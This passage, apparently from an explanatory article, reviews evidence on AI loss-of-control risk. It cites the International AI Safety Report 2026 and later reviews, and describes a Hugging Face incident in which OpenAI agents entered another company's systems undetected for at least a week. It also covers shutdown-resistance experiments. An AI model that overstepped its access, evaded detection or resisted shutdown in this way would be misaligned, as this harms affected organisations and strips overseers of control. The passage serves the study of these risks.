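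In February 2026, the report concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. Models had shown some of the relevant abilities in laboratories, but they usually failed in basic ways or were detected. The Hugging Face attack five months later was not a loss of control by the report's definition, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down. But it weakens the case that models will usually fail or be detected, since the agents got into another company's systems and OpenAI took at least a week to find out.

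Later reviews are still cautious. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), experiments on abilities such as resisting shutdown provide evidence about components of a loss of control, but don't show that current systems can cause a full one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rates the support for such scenarios as weak so far, but attributes this to immature testing methods and warns against concluding that the risk is low.

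These assessments provide even less information about the gradual route. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on *active* loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. Its discussion of human autonomy covers only part of the *passive* kind, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily. Laboratory tests can show whether a model resists being switched off, but not whether a government that no longer needs its citizens' work will go on listening to them.
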